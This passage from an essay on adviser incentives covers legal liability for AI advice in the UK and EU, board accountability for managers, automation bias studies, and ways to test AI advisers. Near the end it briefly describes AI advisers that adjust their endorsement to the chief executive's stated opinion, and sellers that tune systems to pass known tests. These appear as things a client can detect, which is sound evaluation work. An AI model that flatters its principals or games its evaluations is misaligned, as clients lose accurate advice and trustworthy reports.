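A consultant who cares only about money will skip the analysis that would have prevented the mistake if it costs £300,000 and they expect to pay less than that in damages, even though it would have saved the client £5 million. If the contract also caps damages at £1 million, the expected damages fall to £40,000. Reputation strengthens the incentive to do the analysis, at least when the case becomes public.

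The standard of competence can also encourage advisers to imitate each other. An adviser who gave the advice other competent firms would have given usually has a good defence, however badly it turned out. An adviser who disagreed with them for good reason is in more danger if the advice fails.

English law will probably treat AI advice much the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks existing contract and negligence law will cover most cases. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that the contract between an AI provider and its user will often settle who bears the risk. The provider usually writes that contract, which is bad for clients who use an AI adviser directly.

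A client whose human adviser used AI is in a stronger position. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has told them that they remain accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. The taskforce also considered whether professionals could be liable for failing to use AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. If courts decide that they can be liable for this, some advisers will use AI to protect themselves, whether or not it improves their advice.

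The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A company can't use its terms and conditions to avoid liability. A firm that sells somebody else's AI under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so a consultancy with a branded AI tool could be liable too.

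But a business can't use the directive to recover a purely financial loss from bad advice, for several reasons:

- Only people can claim for their own losses, so a company can't.
- The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text from just before signature, explains that purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself.
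- A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An AI adviser that gives worse advice than its rivals may be perfectly safe, and the existence of a better product doesn't make it defective.
- The rules don't apply to information, or to services as such. An AI system is a product, but a developer could argue that a written recommendation is only information.

Under these rules, a manufacturer can't claim anything if an AI adviser tells it to close its most profitable factory, and an individual can't claim for savings lost on an AI's share tip. Someone who is injured because an AI gave a dangerous instruction might be able to claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for AI agents that handle money, and reports JPMorgan's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. The directive doesn't affect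 other kinds of claim, so a business can still sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses as well as individuals. It would have made some negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that somebody's fault had caused the AI's output. But it didn't cover contract claims, the kind most clients of an AI adviser would have, and national law would still have decided which losses could be compensated. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The official notice followed that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

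*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison works well for injuries but less well for advice, because bad advice is harder to notice than an exploding charger.

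Making advisers more liable for failed advice would give them more reason to be accurate, but it would also make them more useful to managers who want somebody to blame.

### Judging the person who hired the adviser

The remedies so far act on the adviser. If a manager hires advisers for protection from blame, the board also has to change what the manager gains from hiring them. Punishing failure more severely, the obvious response, can make the problem worse.

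In the payroll example, hiring an adviser raised the failure rate from 20% to 30%, but the adviser took most of the blame, so the manager's expected penalty fell from 20 to 12, a gain of 8. If the manager's share of the cost, F, is 10, that gain is too small, and the manager decides alone. If the board then doubles the penalty for failure, the manager's expected penalty is 40 alone and 24 with the adviser. The adviser is now worth 16 to the manager, who hires one, so the harsher penalty raises the failure rate from 20% to 30%.

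The board would do better to stop reducing the blame on managers who followed an adviser. The adviser in this example fails one and a half times as often as the manager would alone, so a manager who still bears at least two thirds of the blame gains nothing by hiring one. Managers who bear more blame may become too timid, but the board can prevent that by lowering the penalty for everybody. Halving the penalty for a failed plan encourages sensible risks just as much as letting an adviser take half the blame, without rewarding managers for hiring one.

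Boards can also judge how a manager reached a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when

- they know about it before they form an opinion;
- they don't know what the audience wants to hear;
- the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy;
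- the audience cares about how they decided more than about the result;
- they think the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

Companies often fail to meet these conditions. If the chief executive has already said that a division should close, a manager who has to justify a recommendation will probably look for reasons to close it. If the board asks for an explanation only after the plan has failed, the manager will defend the plan. A famous consultant's report is useful in both cases, so a badly designed requirement to justify decisions can also make managers more likely to hire consultants for protection from blame.

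In the tournament by Chang and colleagues, judging people on results worked better than judging their reasoning, which seems to contradict this. But the forecasters were scored on many questions, so luck had time to even out, and they couldn't blame anyone else for their scores. A manager who makes one large decision every three years is in a different position. Boards should therefore judge results where a manager makes many similar decisions, and judge the process where there are only a few.

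Accountability can also stop people from trusting a machine too much. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Some students missed problems that the aid had failed to report, or followed its instructions when more reliable information contradicted them. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer of these errors.

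The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance didn't reduce such errors. Pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a company can't solve the problem just by stating in a policy who is responsible for AI's mistakes. Managers also lack the pilots' instruments, so even those who want to check a strategic recommendation may have nothing to check it against.

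Decision-makers can record their own forecasts before they see the advice, which takes little effort and gives the client a baseline for judging the adviser. If a manager does this 50 times, the client can compare the manager's scores with the adviser's and see whether the advice adds anything. The records also make it easier to spot advice bought to justify a decision already made. A manager who was 95% sure of a plan before hiring a consultant to assess it probably didn't need the assessment to decide.

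Recording a forecast may also make people less likely to follow an AI when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they were just shown the suggestion and an explanation. But the designs that helped most were also the ones people liked least, so managers who can choose their own software will probably not choose one of these.

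People may cling to what they have written down, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this is more likely if they expect to defend it. A client should therefore score the manager's first forecast without asking the manager to justify it, and let the manager change it freely after hearing the advice.

Governments could also publish evaluations of the advice they buy. For each large contract, an auditor would record what the adviser recommended and predicted, what the client did, and what happened. Officials would then find it harder to gain legitimacy from a firm with a poor record, and other clients could check a firm's record before hiring it.

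A check deters exaggeration more when its result is published, because more clients see it. In the earlier calculation, exaggerating paid unless clients checked more than 25% of the time, assuming an adviser who was caught lost five future sales. If publication raises that loss to 25 sales, the threshold falls to 5%, so a government could get the same deterrent effect by evaluating one contract in 20, chosen at random. The department that hired the adviser shouldn't write the evaluation, because a finding that the advice was poor would also reflect badly on the department. Even an independent auditor often couldn't tell what would have happened without the advice, but could show whether the adviser's predictions came true.

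### Which remedies suit AI advisers

Scoring advisers on their accuracy is most practical when the adviser is an AI. Suppose one system is right about 82% of a client's cases and another about 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the client needs about 3,100 cases to tell which is more accurate. A bank with old loan applications, or an insurer with old claims, could run that test in a day, while a human adviser who took one case a week would need about 60 years.

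The client should test the system on its own unpublished records, to avoid cases from the model's training data. It should keep the test secret from the seller, who could otherwise tune the system to pass it. If the client asks for probabilities, it can calculate a Brier score and see whether the system is overconfident. Old records have gaps, since a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. When the developer replaces the model, the client has to repeat the test.

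Some tests of an adviser work even when nobody knows the right answer. A client can describe the same plan to an AI adviser hundreds of times, saying half the time that the chief executive likes it and half the time that the chief executive dislikes it. If the system endorses the plan 80% of the time in one case and 40% in the other, it is responding to the chief executive's opinion rather than to the plan. A client couldn't test a consulting firm this way, because the firm's staff would remember the plan.

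The second need is to hold decision-makers accountable, because a manager who would rather not test an AI adviser can skip the test. A board can require managers to show test results before they buy an AI adviser, and can refuse to accept "the AI recommended it" as an excuse. This accountability matters more than scoring for rare decisions such as mergers, where a company has few past cases to test the AI on, and when a consulting firm supplies the AI under a contract that doesn't let the client test it.

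Third, a seller's contract could promise a maximum error rate on a sample of the client's cases, with the fee refunded if the system exceeds it. That is much clearer than promising a successful restructure, and an insurer could price the risk. But the contract depends on the same tests as scoring, so it can only supplement scoring, not replace it.

Liability is the least useful form of accountability for business advice because it arrives years after the mistake, requires proof of what would have happened with better advice, and is often limited by the seller's contract. It is much more useful where bad advice injures people, because the victims usually had no chance to test the system before somebody else relied on it.
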